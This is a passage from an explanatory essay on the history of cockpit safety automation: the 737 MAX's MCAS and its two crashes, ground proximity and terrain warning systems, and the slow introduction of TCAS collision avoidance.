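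Airbus first told crews how to switch off a unit that behaved this way. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew followed the procedure and had no upset. Airbus then redesigned the filter. Investigators never found out what had caused the spikes, but the cause mattered less once the new filter stopped such spikes from reaching the controls.

### What MCAS was for

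The 737 MAX is a 1960s design with new engines, which are larger than the old ones and sit further forward and higher on the wing. At high angles of attack, the engine casings produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the control column becomes easier to pull back as the aircraft approaches a stall. Certification rules require the column to get steadily harder to pull, which discourages pilots from pulling too far.

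Boeing fixed this with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

People still disagree about whether MCAS was stall protection. News reports after the first crash, such as DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*, called it an "anti-stall" system. Boeing rejected that description, and the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. Code7700, a site for professional pilots, says it electronically makes the MAX behave like earlier 737s near the stall. Patrick Ky, then head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, said in January 2021 that test flights showed the aircraft was stable, with no tendency to pitch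 up, even without MCAS.

Boeing's description of MCAS's purpose is more accurate, but the press description is close to what the crews experienced, because MCAS, like a stick pusher, forced the nose down based on the measured angle of attack. Boeing's description also makes the risk harder to justify. A stick pusher can prevent a deadly accident, which may justify an occasional false activation. If the MAX was safe to fly without MCAS, the system could save few lives to offset that risk.

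### One sensor, repeated pushes and nothing in the manual

The 737 has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Half a century earlier, the Trident's stick pusher had required two probes to agree before it activated.

Boeing's first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. It needed both a high g reading and a high angle of attack to activate, so one faulty vane could not set it off. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where a larger movement is needed for the same effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g condition.

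A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again if the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released them. Two full activations without correction could bring the stabiliser close to its nose-down limit. Pulling back on the column, which stopped other kinds of automatic trim on the 737, didn't stop MCAS.

Boeing accepted these risks because it assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. It expected them to treat the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a memorised checklist, and cut off electric power to the trim. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

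Airline pilots were even less prepared, because their manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out, and the FAA agreed. Money was part of the reason, since Boeing had promised airlines that 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

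### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement left-hand vane to a Lion Air MAX. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker warned of a stall from take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The crew, who had a third pilot riding with them in the cockpit, cut off the electric trim and completed the flight with the stick shaker still vibrating.

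They then logged the faulty speed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or the trim cutout. Mechanics worked on those faults and released the aircraft. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), identifies the incomplete log as the reason nobody repaired the real fault.

The next morning a new crew took off with the same bad vane. The stick shaker started at once, along with warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When they raised the flaps, MCAS began repeatedly trimming the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. He handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. Within about a minute the nose had dropped too far to recover, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

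*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the nine contributing factors listed by the Indonesian investigators. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on a single sensor, the information missing from the manuals, the badly calibrated vane, the incomplete log and the crew's handling of the emergency. Another was the lack of a working alert to tell the crew that their two vanes gave different readings. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display.

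The crash therefore can't be blamed on one failure alone. Still, airlines have to expect most of the other kinds of failure, such as repair shops making mistakes and tired crews leaving things out of logs. Had MCAS also checked a second sensor, this bad vane would have given the crew a false stall warning and some unreliable instruments, which is unpleasant but survivable.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

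Boeing and the FAA responded within days by reminding crews of the runaway-stabiliser checklist, and Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators ordered airlines to pass on instructions but did not require formal training for pilots. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a design change. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

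On 10 March 2019, the left vane of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The stick shaker started, and MCAS pushed the nose down once the flaps were up. This crew had received the new instructions and cut off the electric trim. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and at that speed the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Less than three minutes later, they appear to have switched the electric trim back on. MCAS operated again, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

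The official investigators disagreed about this crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022 and summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading. It attributes the reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out its evidence. It also called the report's finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information on MCAS to all operators four months before the crash. The NTSB believed that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered.

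The NTSB is probably right that the pilots could have recovered, and the previous Lion Air crew had done so. But of the first three crews known to have faced the fault in service, two died, and the second of those two had been given instructions for handling it. A safeguard that depends on startled people in a noisy cockpit responding correctly has all the weaknesses of a warning system, and in this case the safeguard itself caused the emergency.

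### The changes that returned the MAX to service

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA lifted its order 20 months later. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* and AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) set out most of what it required:

- MCAS now compares both vanes and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and never so strongly that the pilot can't overcome it by pulling on the column.
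- The alert for disagreeing vanes works on every aircraft.
- Boeing rerouted wiring that a short circuit could have used to move the stabiliser.
- Pilots have revised checklists and must practise the failures in a simulator.
- Airlines had to test the sensors and make a check flight before returning each aircraft to service.

None of these measures was new technology. A two-sensor comparison would have been cheap to include from the start.

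### Stall warnings on the 737 in 2026

The software stopped a bad vane from moving the stabiliser, but a bad vane could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed display. Boeing has since developed an "enhanced angle-of-attack" system to deal with this. Its engineers describe five monitors in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that check whether each vane behaves as expected. For example, a vane should swing up briefly at liftoff and then settle near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If it doesn't, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message naming the left or right vane.

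Boeing's engineers checked several million 737 flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. That is encouraging, but Boeing was testing its own design against failures that had already happened. The test doesn't show whether the monitors would catch a failure nobody had seen before, like the one on Qantas 72.

Pilots also get a switch to turn off a stick shaker that won't stop. Canada's regulator insisted on it because the noise and vibration make the aircraft harder to fly. Unlike the Trident's override lever, the MAX switch silences only a warning, and the new message lets pilots check whether that warning is false before using the switch.

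Congress has made both features compulsory, but on a slow timetable. In December 2022 it exempted the last two MAX models, the 737-7 and 737-10, from a new standard for cockpit alerts, and in return required both features on the whole MAX fleet. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the deadlines run from the certification of the 737-10, so every delay to that aircraft also delayed the retrofit. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026. Newly built MAXs must therefore have the features from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

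Older 737s have a different sensor problem, because their angle-of-attack vanes can freeze. In August 2026 the FAA proposed vane heaters for 133 US-registered 737-300s, -400s and -500s, after frozen vanes of a related type set off false stick-shaker warnings on MD-90 airliners. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026) estimates that the heaters cost $2,125 per aircraft, but that other modifications could add up to $109,883. Moisture can freeze both vanes at once, as it did near Perpignan, and comparing their readings would then not reveal the fault.

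### Was fast adoption a good thing?

The Airbus limits and MCAS both arrived as part of a new aircraft, with no retrofit and no need to win over individual pilots. They differed in almost everything else:

| | Airbus limits | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | Three, compared | One | Two, compared |
| If sensors disagree | Rejects the odd one out, or drops the protection | Follows its one sensor | Stays off |
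| Repeated action | Yes, while readings show a limit at risk | Yes, five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | Once per event |
| Can the pilot overpower it? | Not in normal operation | Not with the column alone | Yes, with the column |
| In pilots' manuals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training | Part of learning the aircraft | None | Simulator sessions |

Airbus's computers have more power over the pilot than MCAS ever had, so limited authority doesn't explain the difference in outcomes. That power is tolerable because it relies on several sensors and because the computers stop overriding the pilot when the data are doubtful. When the filter for bad sensor data failed on Qantas 72, the false command ended in less than two seconds, whereas MCAS kept pushing the nose down for as long as its one vane was wrong.

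Disclosure also mattered. Airbus advertised its flight limits and pilots attacked them in public for years, so crews knew what the computers would do. MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they could not judge whether to trust it. If Boeing had needed to explain the system to sceptical airline pilots in 2016, one of them might well have asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack vane broke.

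Slow adoption is not necessarily safer. If the flight limits explain even half of the fall in loss-of-control accidents, delaying the A320 for ten years to satisfy its critics would have led to many more deaths. But fast adoption spreads a safeguard's harms as well as its benefits. Boeing put MCAS, which relied on an untested assumption about pilots, into more than 350 aircraft in less than two years.

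## Ground proximity warning: from the 1974 mandate to terrain maps

About once a month in the 1960s and 1970s, a crew somewhere in the world flew a working airliner into the ground or the sea. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). It usually happens at night or in cloud, when pilots overestimate their altitude or mistake their position. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) sorted 126 fatal accidents to passenger aircraft by cause. In 48 of them, the crew had flown into high ground or come down short of the runway. Those crashes killed more than 2,000 people, more than any other cause.

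The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) alerts pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The crew still have to pull up, whereas some fighters now have systems that pull up automatically. US regulators made GPWS compulsory in December 1974, but the early versions gave so many unwanted warnings that, before the first deadline arrived, airlines won permission to fly with them switched off.

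### How GPWS worked

Don Bateman, a Canadian engineer who joined a small Seattle-area firm, United Control, in 1958 and kept notebooks on crashes, invented the ground proximity warning system. According to *GPWS and Don Bateman* (Levin, 2016), he developed it with Scandinavian Airlines, which had lost an aircraft to controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) in Turkey in 1960. It relied on the radio altimeter, then a new instrument, which bounces radio waves off the ground below to measure the aircraft's height above it. An ordinary altimeter measures air pressure, so its reading doesn't change when the ground rises.

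A computer combined the radio height with the rate of descent, the position of the wheels and flaps, and the radio beam that guides aircraft down to some runways. ICAO's *Aviation Safety*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, lists five modes, each for a different danger:

1. The aircraft is descending too fast for its height.
2. The gap between the aircraft and the ground is closing too fast, usually because the ground is rising.
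3. The aircraft is losing height after take-off.
4. The aircraft is close to the ground without its wheels and flaps set for landing.
5. The aircraft is too far below the runway's guidance beam, or glideslope.

In a typical warning, a light came on and the crew heard a "whoop whoop" followed by "pull up".

### Why measuring straight down was not enough

In September 1971 an Alaska Airlines Boeing 727 hit a ridge near Juneau, killing all 111 people aboard. Two weeks later Bateman had a pilot fly a small plane along the same path with his device on board. The device sounded in time for the small plane to climb away, but he concluded that an airliner would still have crashed.

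A radio altimeter detects a mountain only once the aircraft is over its slope, so it gives little warning of steep ground and none of a cliff. Suppose an airliner is flying level at 250 knots (about 420 feet per second), 2,000 feet above a valley floor. If the ground ahead rises 1 foot in every 6, the aircraft will hit it about 28 seconds after crossing the foot of the slope. If it rises at 45 degrees, the crew have less than 5 seconds, and the computer needs part of that time to recognise the danger.

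The same geometry causes nuisance alarms. An aircraft on a normal approach at 160 knots descends at about 850 feet per minute. If it crosses a ridge that rises 1 foot in 10, the gap between aircraft and ground closes at about 2,500 feet per minute. For a few seconds the radio altimeter's readings look like those of an aircraft about to crash, although the ground may fall away again well below the flight path. Flying faster makes this worse, because rising ground closes the gap at a rate equal to the aircraft's speed multiplied by the slope.

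Designers avoided some unwanted alarms by turning off mode 4 once the crew had set the wheels and flaps for landing, when an aircraft is meant to be near the ground. This also meant that the system missed some real dangers. The CAA examined a crash in Malaysia in which the crew had descended too early with the aircraft already set for landing, and judged that GPWS would not have helped.

### TWA 514 and the order of events

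On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when a horn connected to its radio altimeter sounded. The horn sounded again six seconds later, and the aircraft immediately hit Mount Weather, about 25 nautical miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. The crew had descended too soon, partly because pilots and controllers understood the approach clearance differently.

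The FAA proposed the GPWS rule on 12 September, 80 days before this crash, and issued the final version 17 days after it. Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, call the crash a "watershed" that led to the mandate. The crash may well have hurried the decision, but the rulemaking had already begun. The final rule, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, also gave airlines less time to comply than the proposal had. The FAA attributed the shorter deadline to public comments and further investigation, and mentioned "recent air carrier accidents" without naming any.

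Among later accounts, Aviation Today dates the mandate to 1973. Others give 1974 but don't mention that airlines had until the end of 1975 to install the equipment, or that it did not have to work until even later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 1974 | FAA proposes the rule |
| 1 December 1974 | TWA 514 crashes |
| 18 December 1974 | FAA issues the rule |
| 23 January 1975 | The rule takes effect |
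| 28 October 1975 | FAA allows individual airlines to apply for more time, up to 1 June 1976 |
| 24 November 1975 | FAA allows take-offs with GPWS not working until 1 September 1976 |
| 1 December 1975 | Original deadline for fitting GPWS |
| 1 June 1976 | Deadline for adding the glideslope mode |
| 1 September 1976 | GPWS must be working before take-off |

Of the 31 public comments on the proposal, 18 supported it. Several objectors argued that existing instruments and procedures already gave crews enough warning. The FAA agreed that these were adequate as long as crews followed them, but pointed out that accidents kept happening.

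In May 1975 the FAA set a technical standard for GPWS and gave airlines that had already fitted it until January 1977 to modify or replace equipment that did not meet the standard. One commenter complained that this penalised operators for acting before they had to.

### "A black box that nobody trusts"

By October 1975 the airlines' trade association expected only 78.5% of its members' aircraft to have the first four modes by the deadline, because deliveries were late and certification was slow. The FAA recorded this estimate when it agreed to extensions.

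A more serious problem appeared when airlines switched the devices on. At least two major carriers got what the association called an unacceptable number of false and nuisance alarms. Warnings sounded in aircraft that were climbing normally after take-off, cruising at high altitude, or flying correctly down the glideslope over flat ground. The association warned that airlines would be left with "a black box that nobody trusts", because pilots would soon lose confidence in the devices and be almost impossible to win back.

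The FAA expected hundreds of unwanted warnings a week across the industry, and agreed. It kept the requirement to install GPWS but gave airlines up to nine more months to make it reliable, and it could end the exemption sooner for any aircraft type whose problems had been solved. This was a sensible compromise because airlines could not use the unwanted warnings as a reason to stop installing the device, and most pilots would not learn to ignore it before it became reliable.

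British regulators tried to limit nuisance alarms from the start. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1976) changed the American limits for each mode after comparing them with flight recordings. It set a target of 20 seconds' warning but accepted less where 20 seconds would cause too many nuisance alarms. The glideslope mode was likely to give more unwanted warnings than the others, so it was given a milder message, "glide slope", and its own off switch, so that pilots would not start to doubt "pull up" as well.

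The specification also limited false alarms from equipment failures to one in 10,000 flying hours. If flights last two hours, that limit allows 200 false alarms per million flights, while airlines at the time were having roughly 1.5 CFIT accidents per million.

### Fewer crashes, but slow responses

Porter and Loomis counted 17 controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents involving US airlines or airliners in the United States from 1971 to 1975, and only two from 1976 to 1980. In one of those two, the crew ignored a ground proximity warning. Porter and Loomis put the probability of so large a fall happening by chance at less than seven in a million. A simpler test that assumes equal traffic in both periods gives a less extreme but still convincing probability of about 1 in 2,700.

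GPWS doesn't account for the whole decline in crashes. Air traffic control introduced its own low-altitude alarm, which used ground radar, at about the same time. Among incidents that pilots and controllers reported between 1976 and 1980, Porter and Loomis found six that would probably have ended in disaster without a warning. GPWS gave the warning in three of them and the radar alarm in the other three. Crashes were also likely to decline somewhat after such a bad run.

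Pilots were less impressed, and one wrote that GPWS was more likely to cause an accident than prevent one. Porter and Loomis found 29 reports of inappropriate alarms from the two systems, and in more than half, the reporter complained of distraction and lost confidence. During one approach with a flap fault, a GPWS warning was so loud that the crew could not hear each other or the tower. But complaints fell from 11 in 1978 to three in the first ten months of 1980.

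Outside the United States, adoption was patchy. The CAA examined 17 crashes into high ground between 1976 and 1981, all involving aircraft that should have had GPWS under international standards or recommendations. Nine of the aircraft did not have it. Two more had it, but their airlines had disabled it to match other aircraft in the fleet. The CAA thought a warning and a prompt response could have prevented nine of these 11 crashes.

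Four of the other aircraft had working equipment. One crew had 27 seconds' warning but added power and turned without climbing. Another had 13 seconds, stopped descending and flew level until a wing clipped the top of a mountain. A third crew responded correctly, but their older device gave only six seconds' warning. Later models accounted for the aircraft's speed and could warn much earlier.

Crews were still hesitating in the 1990s. Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *The Operation of Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1995) reviewed 113 warnings that Australian crews reported between April and December 1994:

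| Crew's classification | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 66 | 58% |
| Technical fault | 21 | 19% |
| Genuine | 26 | 23% |

Crews took no action in 51 cases, mostly because they could see the ground, and acted immediately in 39. The bureau concluded that crews tended to look first and respond afterwards, as the laboratory studies of unreliable alarms would predict. It also thought that some "nuisance" warnings were genuine. Nearly two-thirds of the warnings came from mode 2, and 40 of the 113 came from around Canberra, where one approach passes over or near several peaks. Cairns, also near high ground, had only nine, possibly because it had recently moved its arrival routes. Changing routes can remove nuisance alarms without making the device less sensitive.

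### Air Inter 148: an airline that refused GPWS

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French domestic airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. But the autopilot was in its other descent mode, in which the same digits commanded 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. It had no GPWS, so the crew received no warning.

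France did not require the device, and Air Inter had chosen not to fit it because it produced many false alarms, as Flight International reported. Jean-Cyril Spinetta, who had led the airline, later defended that decision.

Air Inter's complaint had some basis. The French Commission of Investigation ran simulations and found that an aircraft's speed is a decisive factor in untimely alarms, which can greatly reduce a crew's confidence. Air Inter had a reputation for fast descents on its short routes, so its pilots might well have heard more alarms than most. But the finding also suggested less drastic remedies than going without GPWS, such as slowing down earlier or adjusting the warning limits, which British rules had allowed since 1976. The commission also noted that some crews elsewhere had crashed despite timely GPWS warnings, and that others had switched the system off.

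### Adding a map

Bateman had wanted a better solution since the Juneau crash. A computer with the aircraft's position and a map of the world's terrain could warn about a mountain several miles ahead. This was impractical in 1971, before personal computers and satellite navigation, and governments kept much of the necessary map data secret.

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its detailed maps of the world came up for sale. Levin writes that Bateman asked Frank Daly, his director of engineering, to let him buy them. Daly thought Bateman was crazy but agreed, and sent an employee to find the sellers. The data cost millions of dollars, some of which Daly hid from senior management in other accounts. According to Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*, Bateman also hired college students to search German maps from the First World War, and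 the US government eventually released some of its own data.

The result was the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS). Regulators use the broader name terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), because other companies make similar devices. It works as follows:

1. The computer takes the aircraft's position, altitude and speed and projects its path forward.
2. It compares that path with a stored database of terrain and obstacles.
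3. A cockpit map shows high ground in yellow and red, so the crew may notice a problem before any alarm.
4. If the path runs into terrain, the first warning can come about 60 seconds before impact.
5. If the crew do not respond, more urgent warnings follow, ending with "pull up".

The old modes still run in the background. The map also helps prevent some nuisance alarms, because the computer can distinguish a ridge the aircraft will clear from one it will hit.

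### Cali and the second mandate

Bateman had working prototypes by the early 1990s. Ed Soliday, United Airlines' director of safety, flew with one and was immediately convinced, and United helped test it. Most other airlines were not interested. A senior executive at American Airlines told Daly, "We don't want another box."

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night. The crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight computer, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Its ordinary GPWS sounded 13 seconds before impact. The pilots applied full power and pulled up but left the speed brakes extended, and the aircraft hit a ridge. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

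Within days, American wanted the new system, according to Bateman and Daly. The airline became the first to commit voluntarily to fitting its whole fleet, and United followed. Capt. Brent Blackwell, a manager at American, told Flight International's Learmount that EGPWS had "almost universal acceptance" among the airline's crews. Lopez reported in the same magazine that Alaska and Delta had also adopted it before the FAA proposed a rule. He put the cost of equipping the US airline fleet at $600 million or more, with an average of $92,500 per aircraft.

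The FAA took longer. It commissioned two studies, which found that EGPWS could have prevented 95% to 100% of the CFIT accidents they examined from 1985 to 1995, assuming crews responded properly. The FAA proposed a rule in August 1998 and issued it on 29 March 2000. Turbine-powered aircraft built after March 2002 had to be built with the system, and older ones needed it by 29 March 2005, more than nine years after the Cali crash.

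The FAA's 2000 rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System*, covers private and corporate aircraft with six or more passenger seats as well as airliners. Business operators wanted an exemption, but the FAA refused because these aircraft had too many controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents. It allowed smaller aircraft to use a cheaper version of the warning system. After parachutists and their operators sent 254 form letters, it also exempted skydiving flights, which take place in good visibility near a familiar airfield.

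### Unwanted warnings since the map

A Honeywell analysis of 500,000 flights in 2005 suggested that crews could expect up to 60 EGPWS warnings per million departures, FlightGlobal reported. At that rate, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career would hear about one.

Many of those warnings are still unwanted. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a CAA study from 2005–06 that found seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one. In the study's flight-recorder data, 12 of 54 warnings were genuine, a lower ratio of three and a half to one. Bateman blamed database errors for about two-thirds of unwanted warnings and said airlines could avoid most of them by installing free updates and connecting the system to GPS. Dependence on GPS has also become a weakness. Since 2023, fake satellite signals broadcast near war zones have set off terrain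 warnings in aircraft cruising safely at high altitude.

Distrust of the terrain database can also be fatal. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia flew into Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. Its terrain system warned the crew 38 seconds before impact, but Indonesian investigators found that the captain had switched the warning off, apparently because he thought the database was wrong.

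### How much of the fall in accidents was due to the warnings?

The airline CFIT accident rate fell from about 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s to 0.15 by 2015, according to Aviation Week and Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* (2023). The later figure is probably an average over several years, since only one such accident happened in 2015. Most of the remaining accidents happened where regulators did not require terrain warnings.

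Much else changed over those 50 years. Electronic displays and better navigation helped crews know where they were, and the Flight Safety Foundation gives these advances much of the credit for a sevenfold fall between 1997 and 2017. More runways gained glideslope beams, radar controllers got their own alarms, and airlines improved their training. In 1992 the foundation set up an international task force of more than 150 representatives, which aimed to halve CFIT accidents in five years.

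The record of aircraft equipped with the new system is stronger evidence. In an FAA report, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, Potter (2006) found no CFIT accident involving a US-registered aircraft that had it. Ten years later, Levin reported that equipped US commercial passenger planes still had not had a fatal CFIT accident. This comparison isn't perfect either, because US airlines also had good training and radar coverage. But CFIT had been the leading cause of death in airline accidents, and better displays and training alone are unlikely to have reduced those deaths to zero.

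### Helicopters

The 2000 rule left out helicopters. One night in March 2004, a helicopter carrying eight oil workers to a drilling ship crashed into the Gulf of Mexico, killing all ten people on board. In 2006 the NTSB recommended terrain warnings for all turbine helicopters with six or more passenger seats. Potter explains that the FAA wanted to evaluate existing equipment first, because frequent false or nuisance alarms would reduce the equipment's benefit.

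The concern was reasonable, because helicopters routinely fly a few hundred feet above the ground and land in fields or on oil platforms, which would trigger an airliner's terrain warnings. The FAA issued a separate technical standard for helicopters in 2008. In 2014 it required air ambulance helicopters to have terrain warning systems by April 2017, but left them voluntary for the other commercial helicopters the NTSB had wanted to include. European rules require them on larger helicopters built since 2019 that carry passengers offshore.

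In 1975 the FAA faced much the same problem with airliners. It made airlines install the equipment and gave them nine months to fix the alarms, and accidents involving controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) then fell sharply. With helicopters, the FAA waited for better equipment before requiring it, and even air ambulances did not have to carry it until 11 years after the NTSB recommended it.

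## TCAS: the collision warning that took 37 years to reach the airliner fleet

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon in Arizona, killing all 128 people aboard. US airlines then began looking for a device that would warn pilots of a collision even if air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart. The final deadline for fitting one to every large airliner in US airspace was 30 December 1993, 37 years after the accident. By comparison, ground proximity warning had gone from a proposed rule to working equipment in two years.

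The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. An aircraft can measure its height above the ground without help from other aircraft, but TCAS can detect another aircraft only if that aircraft also carries suitable equipment. This made TCAS harder to design than ground proximity warning, and harder to introduce one airline at a time.

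### How TCAS works

TCAS relies on transponders, radios that reply automatically to a signal and usually include the aircraft's altitude in the reply. Controllers' radar uses the same replies. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe the process:

1. About once a second, TCAS sends out a signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply.
2. The time a reply takes gives the distance to the other aircraft, and successive replies show how fast the gap is closing.
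3. The computer estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. It also projects both aircraft's climb or descent forward in a straight line.
4. If a collision looks possible within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory (TA) prompts them to look for the other aircraft.
5. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb, climb", follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. A cockpit instrument shows how fast to climb or descend.
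6. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. If both computers pick the same direction, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses.

Time is a better trigger than distance because closing speeds vary so much. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are almost 9 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet. If one is overtaking the other at a closing speed of 100 knots, they are less than 1 nautical mile apart 35 seconds before they meet.

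TCAS calculates its instructions for a pilot who takes 5 seconds to react, then accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. From level flight, this moves the aircraft about 460 feet in 25 seconds. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, it moves only about 335 feet in that time. TCAS first selects the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest instruction that gives enough separation, which may be just not to descend.

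TCAS does not order turns, because it cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough. It also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In September 2006, a business jet whose transponder had stopped transmitting collided with a Boeing 737 over the Amazon. Both aircraft had TCAS, but neither crew received a warning, and all 154 people on the 737 died.

### Why the early designs failed

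The first collision avoidance systems worked only between aircraft that carried the same special equipment. If 10% of aircraft had it, each would be protected from only a tenth of the others, and only 1% of possible pairs of aircraft would be protected. The first buyers would therefore pay the full price for very little benefit.

The FAA followed the industry's work on collision warning systems but did not develop or evaluate any itself until 1971, after congressional hearings on collisions. By 1975 it had evaluated three rival designs. It concluded that they gave good protection in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989). The OTA, which advised Congress on technology, adds that radar control was improving at the same time and was much more versatile than any of the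 three designs.

The Beacon Collision Avoidance System, a design demonstrated in 1974, used ordinary transponders. Airliners, military aircraft and most private aircraft already had them, so the first airline to buy the system could benefit at once. But the system caused too much radio interference in busy airspace, because its signals and the replies used the same frequencies as controllers' radar. Solving that required expensive equipment on the ground.

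In June 1981, the FAA's administrator, J. Lynn Helms, chose an improved version that needed no ground equipment and renamed it TCAS. To limit interference, its engineers made each unit count the other TCAS units nearby and transmit at lower power when there were many. Together, the units are meant to take up no more than 2% of any transponder's time. A new type of transponder, Mode S, also let TCAS address one aircraft at a time instead of triggering replies from every aircraft in range.

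### From San Diego to the 1987 law

Two more collisions kept up the pressure for a collision warning system. On 25 September 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 hit a small Cessna over San Diego, killing 144 people, including seven on the ground. The FAA expanded its work on the transponder-based system. On 31 August 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a small Piper collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, including 15 on the ground.

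The Piper's transponder did not report altitude, so TCAS could have shown the Aeroméxico crew that an aircraft was near but could not have given them an instruction to climb or descend. Airlines therefore also needed private pilots to buy transponders that reported altitude.

The FAA proposed a TCAS rule in August 1987. That December, Congress passed a law requiring TCAS and directing the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders in certain airspace. The law gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS and airlines another 30 months to install it on aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, which set the installation deadline at 30 December 1991. Kuchar and Drumm put the deadline at the end of 1992, but the FAA's final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), gives the 1991 date. Congress later allowed the FAA to extend the deadline to 30 December 1993.

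Both technical and institutional obstacles contributed to the delay:

| Period | Technical obstacles | Institutional obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–74 | Every aircraft needed special equipment, which worked poorly in dense traffic | FAA left development to industry until 1971 |
| 1974–81 | Radio interference | No requirement to install a system |
| 1981–87 | Standards and software still developing | FAA proposed no rule until a year after Cerritos |
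| 1988–93 | Separate approval for each aircraft type, and more software changes | Shortage of technicians, no international standard, extended deadline |

Engineering problems explain most of the delay before 1981. After that, the lack of a deadline probably mattered more. Helms wanted a finished system by 1985, but nobody required airlines to buy one until Congress acted.

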